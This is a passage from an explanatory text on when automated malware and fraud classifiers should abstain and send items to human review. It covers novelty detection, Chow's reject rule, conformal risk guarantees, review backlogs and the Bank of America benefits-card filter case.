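Security researchers began testing these ideas on ageing malware classifiers in the 2010s. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) uses conformal p-values to decide which of a classifier's verdicts to reject. It compares a new app with earlier examples of the class the classifier assigned to it. If too few of those examples look at least as strange as the new app, it rejects the verdict and sets the app aside for analysis.

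Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, found a flaw in the original test. It imitated change over time by combining two separate collections of Android apps, but the malware in them differed far more than malware normally does from one period to the next. A method could therefore score well by detecting that an app came from the other collection. The original procedure was also impractical because it retrained the classifier once for every training example. Barbero and colleagues proposed faster replacements, which they named Transcendent. On their data, the original procedure would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time, compared with 11.5 hours for the fastest replacement.

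Researchers tested Transcendent, which rejects verdicts it judges unreliable, on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The classifier learned from the 2014 apps and then judged each later month without retraining. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. With rejection, two of Transcendent's three versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years on the verdicts they accepted. Over all 48 months, F1 was 0.44 without rejection and 0.76 with the fastest version. Rejecting verdicts based on the classifier's own probabilities gave 0.39, slightly worse than no rejection. Probabilities did much better on a collection of PDF files that changed little over time, so they seem to fail mainly when the data changes, which is when a novelty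 detector is most needed.

The same two versions of Transcendent rejected an average of about 26 apps a day, within the 80 a day that an earlier study estimated an average company could label. F1 on the rejected verdicts was zero in every month, which shows that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that all of these verdicts would have been wrong, but that is too strong, because F1 ignores harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes. Transcendent rejected harmless apps too, and the classifier may have judged many of them correctly.

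Whether a classifier notices something new also depends heavily on how it scores strangeness. Barbero and colleagues illustrate their method with a score that rates an app as stranger the closer it is to the border between the classes. Under that score, an unfamiliar app far from the border looks like a typical member of its class, just as the €1,000 gift card looked like a typical fraud.

A rise in the share of rejected items could also serve as a warning that the classifier is probably getting worse. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested this on six large families of Windows malware. They divided the files into two-month periods, trained small decision trees to tell pairs of families apart, and checked whether Transcendent's rejection rate moved with later changes in accuracy. On a scale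 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation was 0.23 for one version of Transcendent and −0.08 for another. Their own measure, which tracks how the trees' rules change from one period to the next, reached 0.42.

No measure worked for every family. When the trees separated a family from harmless files, one measure had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy changes for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu. Some of this difference is surely noise, because there were so few two-month periods, but an operator could not have relied on any of these measures alone.

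Artificial drift is easier to detect. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) also compared rules before and after a change, but used a program that alters malware to evade detection, so the researchers knew exactly when the change occurred. They detected it with 92% accuracy across six families. The contrast with the weak correlations on naturally evolving files is similar to the problem with the first Transcend test, although the two studies measure different things.

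In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) introduced AURORA, a benchmark that tests whether a classifier's confidence continues to match how often it is right, month after month. They found that the confidence of leading malware classifiers was less reliable over time than their strong reported performance suggested. This matters for any system that abstains when confidence is low, because it will still act on errors made with high confidence.

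### When a new family resembles an old one

FARM, a system that Guldemir and colleagues built, uses a Windows file's distance from known malware to tell whether the file is new. A neural network compresses the file's description to 32 numbers. Its training pulls files of the same malware family together and pushes different families apart. FARM then finds dense clusters within each family and gives each cluster a distance limit, based on how far its members lie from its centre. A file outside the limit of its nearest cluster counts as new.

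Guldemir and colleagues trained FARM on eight families and tested it on eight others, with 500 files from each.

| Family absent from training | Files flagged as new, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| imali | 500 |
| wannacry | 499 |
| onlinegames | 482 |
| lydra | 476 |
| hupigon | 466 |
| virut | 428 |
| zlob | 417 |
| vobfus | 98 |

FARM flagged 84% of the files overall, but only 20% of those from vobfus. Vobfus often installs other malware, including fareit and zbot, both of which were in the training data. To test whether vobfus's resemblance to these families explained the low rate, the researchers retrained the network without fareit, then without zbot, then without either. The vobfus files landed next to whichever family remained, and formed a separate cluster only when both were removed. A family that is new to the classifier can therefore fall within the region of a known one, which violates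 the assumption that a gap separates them.

FARM also flagged 32% of newer files from the eight families it had been trained on. It would have named the correct family for just over half of these flagged files, so abstaining on them would have discarded correct answers. For one evolved family, simda, FARM assigned 104 of the 245 unflagged files to the wrong family.

In a comparison, an older method, CADE, flagged 96% of the new files, but 36% of its flags were on familiar files, compared with 16% of FARM's. Which method is better depends on what happens to a flagged file. The test set was all malware, so the experiment didn't test how FARM treats new harmless programs.

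### Sending unfamiliar files to review

*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) presents a system that uses novelty to decide how to handle a verdict. The system accepts a verdict automatically only if the classifier is at least 90% confident, several models largely agree and a few similar checks succeed. Otherwise it sends the file to review, with a special label for severe uncertainty or possible novelty. In tests on three malware datasets totaling 152,000 samples, it accepted 93.1% of the verdicts, of which 0.136% were wrong, and sent the other 6.9% to review.

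A novelty threshold that works on one stream of files can be useless on another. An initial fixed threshold flagged about 5% or 6% of the samples in two datasets but all 8,790 test samples in a third, even though the classifiers were almost perfect on that dataset. Before calibration, the whole system sent 35% of samples to review.

The pooled error rate also hides a bad result on the smallest dataset, where only about 12% of samples are harmless. The system accepted 60% of the verdicts there, and 2.8% of those were wrong. Since it reportedly accepted no malware as harmless, all of these errors must have been harmless samples judged to be malware. If the test data had the same mix as the full dataset, about one harmless sample in seven received a wrong malware verdict that no reviewer would see, and a product that blocks automatically would block those samples.

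Another weakness of EGAMA-RC's novelty score is that it measures how unusual the models' confidence and disagreement are, without using the file's own features. If all the models misjudge a new kind of file with the same high confidence, the file will look ordinary.

### New does not mean harmful

All these methods compare an item with earlier ones. The comparison gives no information about harm, so an operator who treats unfamiliar items as dangerous is adding an assumption. Sometimes the wording includes this assumption, as when Bates and colleagues give the example of a transaction labelled "likely to be fraudulent (i.e., unusual...)". In their example, though, a person then reviews the transaction and may contact the customer, which is a reasonable response to something unusual.

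Blocking every file flagged as new, however, could block mostly harmless files, even if the novelty detector were perfect. Suppose that 1,000 of a million files are malicious, and that 200 of those belong to new families. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the harmless files, or 999, is of a new kind. A perfect detector would flag exactly these 1,199 new files, and only 17% of them would be malicious.

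A realistic detector does worse. If it flags 90% of new files and 0.5% of familiar ones, it flags about 6,070 files, of which about 180 are malicious. Precision falls to 3% because there are so many familiar harmless files.

Novelty is still useful evidence. In this example, 17% of new files are malicious, against 0.08% of familiar ones, so a new file is about 200 times as likely to be a threat. That is a good reason to withhold an automatic "harmless" verdict and examine the file more closely. But 17% is far below the 99% precision that earlier examples set as a target for blocking, so a system needs separate evidence of harm before it blocks a file, such as the file encrypting documents without the user's permission.

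Treating novelty as harm hurts a fairly predictable set of people. Every antivirus product will register a small developer's first release as unusual. A customer who moves abroad and furnishes a flat will make a series of payments unlike any in their history, as might a thief who has just stolen a card. Context can decide whether behaviour is suspicious. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a request for access to the phone's contacts is suspicious from a torch app but not from a messaging app.

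Sometimes most customers change their behavior at once, as when lockdowns began in 2020 and millions of honest people started buying different things in different ways within weeks. The conformal guarantee would not have protected them, because it assumes that new harmless items come from the same population as the calibration set. A detector set to flag 0.5% of payments in January might have flagged many times that share in April. Such a jump would have been a valuable signal to abstain and recalibrate, but blocking every flagged payment would have produced a cascade.

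Because a novelty score proves little, a system can respond to it with a mild check. For suspected fake accounts, Barbero and colleagues suggest asking the owner to solve a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop bots, when the verdict is unreliable, and demanding proof of identity only when it is reliable. How unusual an item must be before the system abstains is a separate decision that depends on the harm each kind of error would do.

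### Familiar items with a new meaning

The reverse failure occurs when an item looks familiar but the correct verdict on it has changed. Barbero and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. The features of incoming items can shift, as when apps start using different system functions. The share of threats can rise or fall. The relation between features and harm can also change, so that the correct verdict for the same features is now different. Only this last kind is concept drift in the strict sense, although security researchers often use the term for all three. Their example of it is a new malware family that the chosen features cannot distinguish from harmless apps, so the classifier starts making mistakes even if neither the features nor the share of threats has changed.

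A novelty score doesn't help here. If 600 of 999 calibration items look at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is 0.6, which gives no reason to abstain or escalate. This is the overlap case from Fang and colleagues' theorem, and more training data of the same kind won't resolve it.

The failure can produce false positives as well as missed threats. Suppose a platform trains its classifier when a slang word appears almost only in harassment, and the people it was used against then adopt it as a friendly greeting. Their posts look just like the abusive posts in the training data, so the classifier removes them with high confidence, and a novelty detector does not flag them. The genuine Adobe emails that Exchange Online mistook for spam are a similar case. Their meaning had not changed, but they probably looked too much like spam the classifier had already seen.

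Better features can sometimes separate the two meanings. A spammer can copy the text of a genuine Adobe notice word for word, but a cryptographic signature from Adobe's mail server is much harder to forge. For the slang word, the relationship between the sender and the recipient might help. Where no such feature exists, only new labels from appeals or audits can reveal the change.

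## When should a system abstain instead of acting?

New labels take time to arrive, and meanwhile the system has to block each item, allow it or send it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how likely the item is to be harmful and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Chow's rule

Researchers call the usual method Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem for character recognition in 1957 and again in 1970. Chow minimized the error rate for a given share of rejected cases, which treats all errors alike. Missed threats and wrong blocks seldom do equal harm, so *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) gives each kind of error its own weight.

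Let $p$ be the probability that an item is a threat, $C_B$ the cost of a wrong block, $C_M$ the cost of a missed threat and $C_R$ the cost of a review. Blocking goes wrong only if the item is harmless, and allowing goes wrong only if it is a threat. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, the expected costs are

$$\text{block: } (1-p)\,C_B \qquad \text{allow: } p\,C_M \qquad \text{review: } C_R$$

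The rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss: allowing, blocking or human review. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is a threat, and let $C_M$, $C_B$ and $C_R$ be the losses from missing a threat, blocking a harmless item and sending an item to review. Allowing beats review when $p < C_R/C_M$, and blocking beats review when $p > 1 - C_R/C_B$. If $p$ falls between these two thresholds, the system abstains and sends the item to a reviewer.

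Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs a company $100, a missed fraud $400 and a review $5. The company should then allow payments whose probability of fraud, $p$, is below $5/400 = 0.0125$, block those with $p$ above $1 - 5/100 = 0.95$ and review the rest.

| Probability of fraud | Cost of blocking | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Best choice | Best choice without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
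| 0.01 | $99 | $4 | $5 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.10 | $90 | $40 | $5 | Review | Allow |
| 0.30 | $70 | $120 | $5 | Review | Block |
| 0.90 | $10 | $360 | $5 | Review | Block |
| 0.97 | $3 | $388 | $5 | Block | Block |

The classifier's probabilities do not all need to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold each probability falls. The system treats payments at 0.96 and 0.99 the same way, but a payment scored 0.96 when it should be 0.90 skips review.

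### What happens without a reviewer

If the company abolishes review, it has to choose between blocking and allowing. The two have the same expected cost when $p = C_B/(C_B + C_M)$, which is 0.20 here, so it should block everything above that. Just above this threshold, nearly four out of five blocked customers are honest, but blocking still has the lower expected cost because a missed fraud costs four times as much as a wrong block.

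At $p = 0.20$ both automatic choices cost $80. This is the highest price at which a review can ever be worthwhile, and in general the review band closes when

$$C_R = \frac{C_B\,C_M}{C_B + C_M}$$

A $5 review is far below this limit. If 1,000 payments each have a 30% chance of being fraudulent, reviewing them all costs $5,000, while blocking them all stops about 700 honest customers and costs $70,000. A company with these costs needs a reason other than wages to act without human review, such as too little time at checkout or too few reviewers.

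The calculation also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it counts only its own lost margin of $10 on a wrong block, and not the customer's trouble, it will stop reviewing payments above $p = 0.5$. If it has no review process, it will block every payment with more than a 2.4% chance of fraud. A company can easily make this mistake because wrong blocks rarely show up in its records.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudge 5% of honest payments and 5% of frauds, the expected cost of a review rises from $5 to $10 + $15p. The review band then shrinks to between about 0.026 and 0.78. Delay can also add to the cost if honest customers give up while they wait.

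Tortorella's experiment shows that the value of abstaining depends on what happens to the rejected case. In a diabetes diagnosis task, a rejection always cost 12.5 units, while an error cost between 25 and 400 units across seven settings. In four of those settings, rejection was not worthwhile, even though an error cost 25 or 50 units, two or four times as much as a rejection. Rejecting a case in those settings also meant losing the 25 or more units that a correct diagnosis would have earned. A payment system would lose the benefit of a correct decision in the same way if review nearly always ended in a lost sale.

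### Error against the share of cases decided

It can be hard to quantify the harm from each mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system handing control back to the driver. They therefore let the operator choose an acceptable error rate and try to decide as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

The classifier decides cases where its confidence is above a threshold and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls as the classifier decides fewer cases.

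Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a neural network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. The network could decide 96% of the test images at a target error rate of 5%, 85% at 2%, and 79% at 1%.

A classifier that can abstain would do much better if it ranked its answers perfectly, accepting every correct one before any wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with this ideal. With 93.5% accuracy, an ideal classifier could decide 93.5% of cases without error. The paper divides the gap between real classifiers and the ideal into five parts: inherently ambiguous cases, the limits of the model, ranking errors, small test samples, and practical problems such as changing data.

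A common remedy is to rescale the classifier's probabilities so that, for example, 90% of its verdicts at 0.90 are correct. Rabanser and Papernot show that this barely improves the curve, since rescaling rarely changes how cases rank. To improve the ranking, engineers need scores that draw on more information, such as the item's own features or the disagreement between several models. Rescaling still matters for Chow's rule, whose thresholds are probabilities. If only 70% of the payments scored at 0.96 are fraudulent, the rule will block them all when it should send them to review.

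A low overall error rate can also be misleading in threat detection. The antivirus classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate was wrong on 1% of files, but about 91% of its blocks were wrong. An operator who wants to limit wrong blocks therefore has to measure the share of blocks that are wrong.

### What a guarantee covers

A threshold can meet its target error rate on a test sample by luck. To allow for this, Geifman and El-Yaniv use the errors in the sample to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate for each threshold they try, then pick a threshold whose limit is below the target. In their experiments, the chance that the true error rate exceeded this limit was at most one in 1,000, provided that test images and future images were independent draws from the same population.

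Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gives a guarantee about the average instead. The operator defines a loss between 0 and some maximum $B$, which must never increase as the system becomes more cautious. With $n$ labelled calibration items and an average loss of $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ on them at threshold $\lambda$, the method uses the least cautious threshold that satisfies

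$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next item is then at most $\alpha$. The second term treats the unseen item as if it had the worst possible loss.

Suppose a company counts a loss of 1 whenever it blocks a harmless item, and wants an average loss of at most 0.001. With 9,999 calibration items, the condition becomes (wrong blocks + 1)/10,000 ≤ 0.001. The company can lower its blocking threshold as long as it wrongly blocks no more than nine of the calibration items.

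This limits wrong blocks as a share of all items. Among a million items, the company could still expect up to 1,000 wrong blocks, and if only 1,000 items were threats, half of its blocks might be wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) separates two goals. Limiting the total harm from a system's actions suits a company with a fixed loss budget, while limiting the average harm per action suits a customer who wants to know how far to trust a block.

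Conformal risk control in its basic form can't guarantee a limit on the average error per action, such as the share of blocks that are wrong. A stricter threshold may remove more correct blocks than wrong ones, so this share can go up. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, the actual risk may come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE, handles both goals. It uses the calibration data to compute a number $E \ge 0$ for each new case, chosen so that the average of $L \times E$ is at most 1, where $L$ is the unknown loss from acting. If the system acts only when $E$ is at least $1/\alpha$, the average loss per case from its actions can't exceed $\alpha$, because $L$ is at most $\alpha \times L \times E$ whenever it acts. A related procedure that compares many cases at once limits the loss per action. Bai and Jin tested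 SCoRE on drug discovery, health predictions and language models, but not on threat classifiers.

### When new items differ from the old

All these methods assume that the new item comes from the same population as the calibration items. Conformal methods need only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new items together is equally likely. The new item is then equally likely to be any of the 10,000, so its expected loss equals their average loss. A file from a new malware family or a payment for a new gift card breaks this assumption, and the calibration average is then no longer a reliable estimate of its expected loss.

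Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much of the guarantee can be lost. They measure change by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. If the items are independent and each calibration item's population is at distance $d$ from the new item's, the error rate can exceed its target by at most about $2d$.

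That bound is too loose to be much help when the target is very low. Suppose a new kind of harmless item makes up 1% of today's traffic and was absent from the calibration data. The distance between the calibration data and today's traffic is then 0.01, so the error rate could exceed its target by up to two percentage points. Blocking every new item would add one percentage point to the error rate, ten times the company's target of 0.1%.

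*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) derives a similar limit for a method that calibrates a model during training. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that nobody can guarantee coverage under arbitrary change, and that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing both populations' densities. An operator can use these formulas to calculate the possible loss of coverage under an assumed change, but normally can't calculate the loss from a real change as it happens.

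Barber and colleagues address this by giving recent calibration items more weight. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But reducing the weight of old data limits how low an error rate the company can certify. If each item counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights add up to at most 99, so the company has in effect only 99 calibration items and can't certify an error rate below 1%. A target of 0.1% requires a total weight of at least 999, so older items must keep more of their weight.

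### Checking the guarantee continuously

Operators check their results every day, and anyone who repeats a test often enough will eventually get a favourable result by chance. Anytime-valid methods account for this. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds simultaneously for all calibration set sizes, but it still assumes that the data come from one unchanging population.

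*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) relaxes that assumption. Its method selects which answers a specialised language model may release, for example to hospital doctors, when an automatic check can determine whether each answer is acceptable. The method keeps a running score for each of 15 confidence thresholds, starting at 1. The score rises slightly when an answer within the threshold passes the check and drops when one fails. With a 5% limit on failures, the percentage drop after a failure is 19 times the percentage rise after a pass.

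If a threshold's true failure rate is at or above the limit, its score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A high score is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe, no matter how often the operator checks the score. The method uses the most permissive threshold that has enough evidence of safety, and releases nothing if no threshold does.

Across 480 simulated streams of answers, the method never exceeded its limit on released failures. Khosravi and Huo also ran 16 tests in which they reordered the answers to imitate severe changes. Releasing every answer exceeded the limit in all 16 tests, while the method stayed within it each time. However, the method released nothing in nine of those tests, although the paper's abstract describes it as "non-refusing" in every test.

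The formal guarantee also allows some excess over the limit, which shrinks as the system gives more answers, and it assumes that drift stays within set bounds. The method would be even harder to apply to fraud because it needs an immediate, correct check on every answer, including those it withholds. A payment company gets its labels weeks late and often gets none for the payments it blocks.

### A malware detector that can reject

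Engineers can train a classifier to abstain instead of adding a threshold afterwards. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) does this for Android malware with reinforcement learning. For each app, the program chooses "harmless", "malware" or "reject", and a rejected app goes into quarantine for manual inspection.

The program receives a reward for a correct verdict and an equal penalty for a wrong one. Both are ten times as large for malware, which makes up about a tenth of the apps, and both increase for more recent apps. If the program abstains on an app it would have judged correctly, it loses ten times the reward it would have received. If it would have been wrong, it receives a reward equal to a tenth of the penalty it avoided. McFadden and colleagues also tried fixed penalties of 0, 0.1 and 1 per abstention.

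This is quite different from Chow's rule. A program given the exact probability of malware would never reject under these rewards, because the verdict opposite to its first choice would always earn more on average than a rejection. DRMD's rejections must therefore come from imperfect learning, so the three costs don't measure what an analyst's time is worth.

The detector was trained on the first year of each of two app collections, then classified apps from the later years without retraining. The table gives its average monthly F1 score, multiplied by 100, with the average number of apps rejected each month in brackets. The collections contain roughly 4,400 apps a month.

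| Apps and description | No rejection | Cost 0 | Cost 0.1 | Cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023, 10,000 features | 60.8 | 64.6 (80) | 67.4 (53) | 62.1 (45) |
| 2021–2023, 379 features | 44.4 | 51.3 (655) | 53.8 (630) | 53.6 (556) |
| 2014–2018, 10,000 features | 58.0 | 60.8 (237) | 61.1 (242) | 58.9 (120) |
| 2014–2018, 379 features | 49.7 | 56.1 (585) | 55.4 (592) | 57.7 (583) |

Rejection improved the score every time, by 1 to 9 points. The detector rejected about one app in seven when it used the shorter description of 379 features, probably because that description contained less information. Even with rejection, none of the scores is high enough for a product that acts without human confirmation.

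With the same number of rejections, DRMD beat the best conventional classifier in 11 of 12 comparisons. It lost the other by 2.3 points, on the newer apps with the longer description and a rejection cost of 1. When the systems could also retrain on apps that analysts had labelled, DRMD lost more often, in one case by nearly 11 points.

A simple cut-off sometimes worked at least as well as learning when to reject. On the 2014–2018 apps with 10,000 features, a version of DRMD that couldn't reject scored 61.3 when the researchers removed its 200 least certain verdicts each month. The version that learned to reject scored 61.1 with 242 rejections. But that version can reject an app as soon as it arrives, while the researchers applied the cut-off at the end of the month.

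### Automation that needs fresh evidence

In the framework that Deng proposed in August 2026, a fraud system may act by itself only while recent evidence supports doing so. The classifier's score only sorts payments into groups. Whether the system may approve or block a group automatically depends on random audits.

The company audits a fixed share of payments chosen at random and waits for their labels. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate from the audits whose labels have arrived. It then adds an allowance for drift, equal to the largest daily change it considers possible multiplied by the average age of the labels. If the total is within the company's risk limit, the system may act on that group of payments; otherwise, analysts decide.

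On one day in Deng's test on payments to online shops, the company had 6,643 mature audits of low-scoring payments. They were 15 days old on average and included 85 frauds. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just below the 2% the company was willing to approve by mistake. With no allowance for drift, the system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically and sent the other 490 to analysts, who also had to audit 308 of the approved ones. Later labels showed that 1.48% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

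If the company had allowed for a rise of only 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06%, and the same evidence would not have been enough to justify that threshold. The next table shows the share of cases that Deng's system could decide automatically under different assumptions about drift. The columns aren't directly comparable, because a period is a day for the shop payments, an hour for the card payments and a longer step for the Bitcoin data.

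| Assumed drift per period, as a share of the risk limit | Online shop payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of these automated decisions are approvals. The framework allowed automatic blocking only for the Bitcoin transactions, even though the error limit permitted up to 5% of blocks to be wrong. A shortage of evidence may partly explain this. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of blocks are wrong takes at least 59 audited blocks with no errors, and more when the company tests many thresholds. The card data contained only 211 frauds in the test period, and a 20% audit would cover about 42 of them.

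More audits provide more evidence but take more of analysts' time. In a separate comparison on the shop payments, people had to review 27.0% of cases with a 5% audit, 23.2% with a 10% audit and 37.6% with a 30% audit.

The framework's main weakness is the drift allowance, which the company must choose in advance. Deng tested the effect of a wrong choice on groups whose true error rate was slightly too high. In the worst case, the framework wrongly permitted automation 4% of the time with the right allowance, 61% with half that allowance, and almost always with no allowance. An allowance that was 50% too large made such mistakes very rare, but cut the chance of approving a safe group from 29.5% to 1.2%. Past data were too sparse to show what the right allowance would have been.

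Deng simulated the audits and delays on public datasets, without analysts, so it is unknown how the framework would work in a real company. The framework also counts the number of payments rather than their value. In the card data, the fraudulent share of the money approved was about three times the fraudulent share of the payments approved.

### Unreliable probabilities on new items

Chow's rule relies on correct probabilities, which are hardest to get for items unlike those the system has processed before. The fraud filter that had never processed a payment above €500 gave a €1,000 gift card a 99.9% probability of fraud. That is well above the 95% threshold, so under the rule the filter would block the purchase without review.

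*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recommends learning the rejection region during training. Tortorella sets the thresholds from measured rates of hits and false alarms, so the scores need not be true probabilities. These methods can correct a consistent error on familiar items, but they learn the correction from old data, which contain no examples of the new gift card.

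The system needs a separate check for novelty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejection because of ambiguity, where the classifier can't separate the classes, from rejection because of novelty, where an item is unlike the training data. The check can run before the classifier and send unfamiliar items to review, whatever probability the classifier would have given them.

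Reviewing flagged files can be worth the expense even with a mediocre detector. In the earlier example of a million files, a realistic detector flagged about 6,070. Reviewing them at $5 each costs about $30,000, as much as 300 wrong blocks at $100 each. About 900 of the flagged files were new and harmless, so the review pays for itself if the classifier would otherwise have blocked a third of them.

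The system can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and act only if the whole range lies beyond a threshold. If several models' estimates for a payment range from 0.96 to 0.99, the system can block it. If they range from 0.30 to 0.99, it should send the payment for review, because blocking it could cost as much as $70 on average. This method fails when all the models are wrong in the same way, and no novelty check will catch a familiar-looking item whose meaning has changed. For those cases the company needs recent labels, such as those from Deng's random audits.

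### Attackers who aim for abstention

Abstention could also help attackers. If a product allows any file it can't classify, a malware author who knows this only has to make a file look unusual or ambiguous. Suppose such a file has a 60% chance of being malicious. Using the payment company's costs, allowing it costs $240 on average and blocking it costs $40. If the file can run while it waits for review, and does its damage at once, review costs $245 on average, which is the $240 from allowing the file plus $5 for the reviewer's time.

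The $5 price in Chow's rule therefore applies only if the system holds the item until the review is over. DRMD's quarantine does this, and so does Microsoft's Defender when it keeps a file closed until the cloud service responds. A payment company can ask the customer to confirm the purchase before it takes the money. Holding items also delays honest people, and to a small developer whose program sits in quarantine for a week, the delay may seem little different from a block, so the cost of a review should include it.

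When an item can't wait or no reviewer is available, the system should fall back on the rule for two choices instead of allowing everything uncertain. In the payment example, that means blocking above 0.20. Attackers can change which choice is right. In the example of a million files, 17% of the new ones were malicious, so at these prices it would be slightly cheaper to allow a new file if nothing else were known about it. If attackers learned to make their files look new and the share doubled to 34%, blocking would be cheaper. A company can notice such a change only if it keeps examining a random sample of the items on which its classifier abstained.

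## What happens when more cases are escalated than people can review?

A review that costs $5 is available only when a reviewer has time to do it. If a classifier starts to abstain twice as often, the company can't double its review staff that same week. Unless a machine takes over some of the reviews, many escalated cases will wait a long time and some will never reach a person.

### How a backlog builds

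Suppose that a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and escalates 1% of them, and that the company has staff for 10,000 reviews a day. Then a new category of item appears and raises escalation to 2%. Reviewers receive 20,000 cases a day and finish 10,000, so after a week 70,000 cases are waiting. With $\lambda$ new cases a day, capacity for $c$ reviews and a surge of $t$ days, the backlog $Q$ and the wait for a case that joins it are

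$$Q = (\lambda - c)\,t \qquad\qquad \text{wait} = \frac{Q}{c}$$

A case escalated at the end of the week waits another seven days. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, at the end of the week they have only reached those from the middle of it, so they don't know how the new category has changed since.

When the surge ends and escalation returns to 1%, reviewers finish only as many cases as arrive, so the backlog stays at 70,000. Even with enough staff for 12,000 reviews a day, the company would need 35 days to clear it.

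Staffing for average demand is risky. In tests of Deng's framework, analysts had to review 24.1% of online shop payments on average, but demand exceeded an illustrative limit of 30% in 8.8% of the periods. For card payments, the average was 46.0%, and demand exceeded the limit in 55.8% of the periods. In at least one simulated hour in twenty, every card payment went to review, because the framework sends analysts everything it lacks the evidence to automate.

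Review matters most when a surge of new items fills the queue. The classifier escalates these items because it can't classify them reliably, so its output is least dependable as a substitute for review. Engineers also need reviewers' findings to train the classifier on the new category. Unfamiliar cases probably take longer to review. If each takes one and a half times as long as an ordinary case, reviewers finish 8,000 cases a day instead of 10,000, and the backlog after a week is 84,000.

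Reviewers can still estimate the share of threats among the new items by checking a random sample. A sample of 400 from the day's 10,000 new items would give that share to within about five percentage points and take about 4% of the day's review capacity. If nearly all are harmless, engineers can let the category through, and escalation falls back to 1%. This works only if software can recognise the category and the items in it are much alike.

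### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. Cardholders who found a withdrawal they hadn't made could file a claim, which the law required the bank to investigate. Claims surged in the summer of 2020, during the pandemic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, describes the bank's response in a *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

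Until September 2020, an investigation could include comparing the withdrawal location with the holder's home, checking cash machine footage and contacting the holder. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the account. The holder could no longer withdraw benefits or receive new ones in the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank had acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

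This was a rule-based filter, which the CFPB calls "a simple set of flags" in its press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The CFPB also confirms that many criminals had obtained benefits and then filed false claims to get more money. But thieves had also stolen from many legitimate cardholders, who had reason to file honest claims.

The bank relied on the filter alone for the claims of more than 100,000 cardholders until 8 June 2021. The CFPB counts about 188,000 rejected claims from people it considers wrongly treated, but it does not say how many rejections were correct, so the filter's precision is unknown. The bank also ran the filter on old claims and reversed more than 11,000 refunds that it had already investigated and granted as permanent. These refunds were the existing stock $B$ in the cascade formula.

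Californians who wanted their accounts back generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or roughly 4,800 calls per staff member. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. If each call had an independent 1% chance of being resolved, a cardholder would need to make 69 calls for an even chance of having one resolved. The bank had been in touch with the department all summer, often weekly, but did not tell it that the filter was coming.

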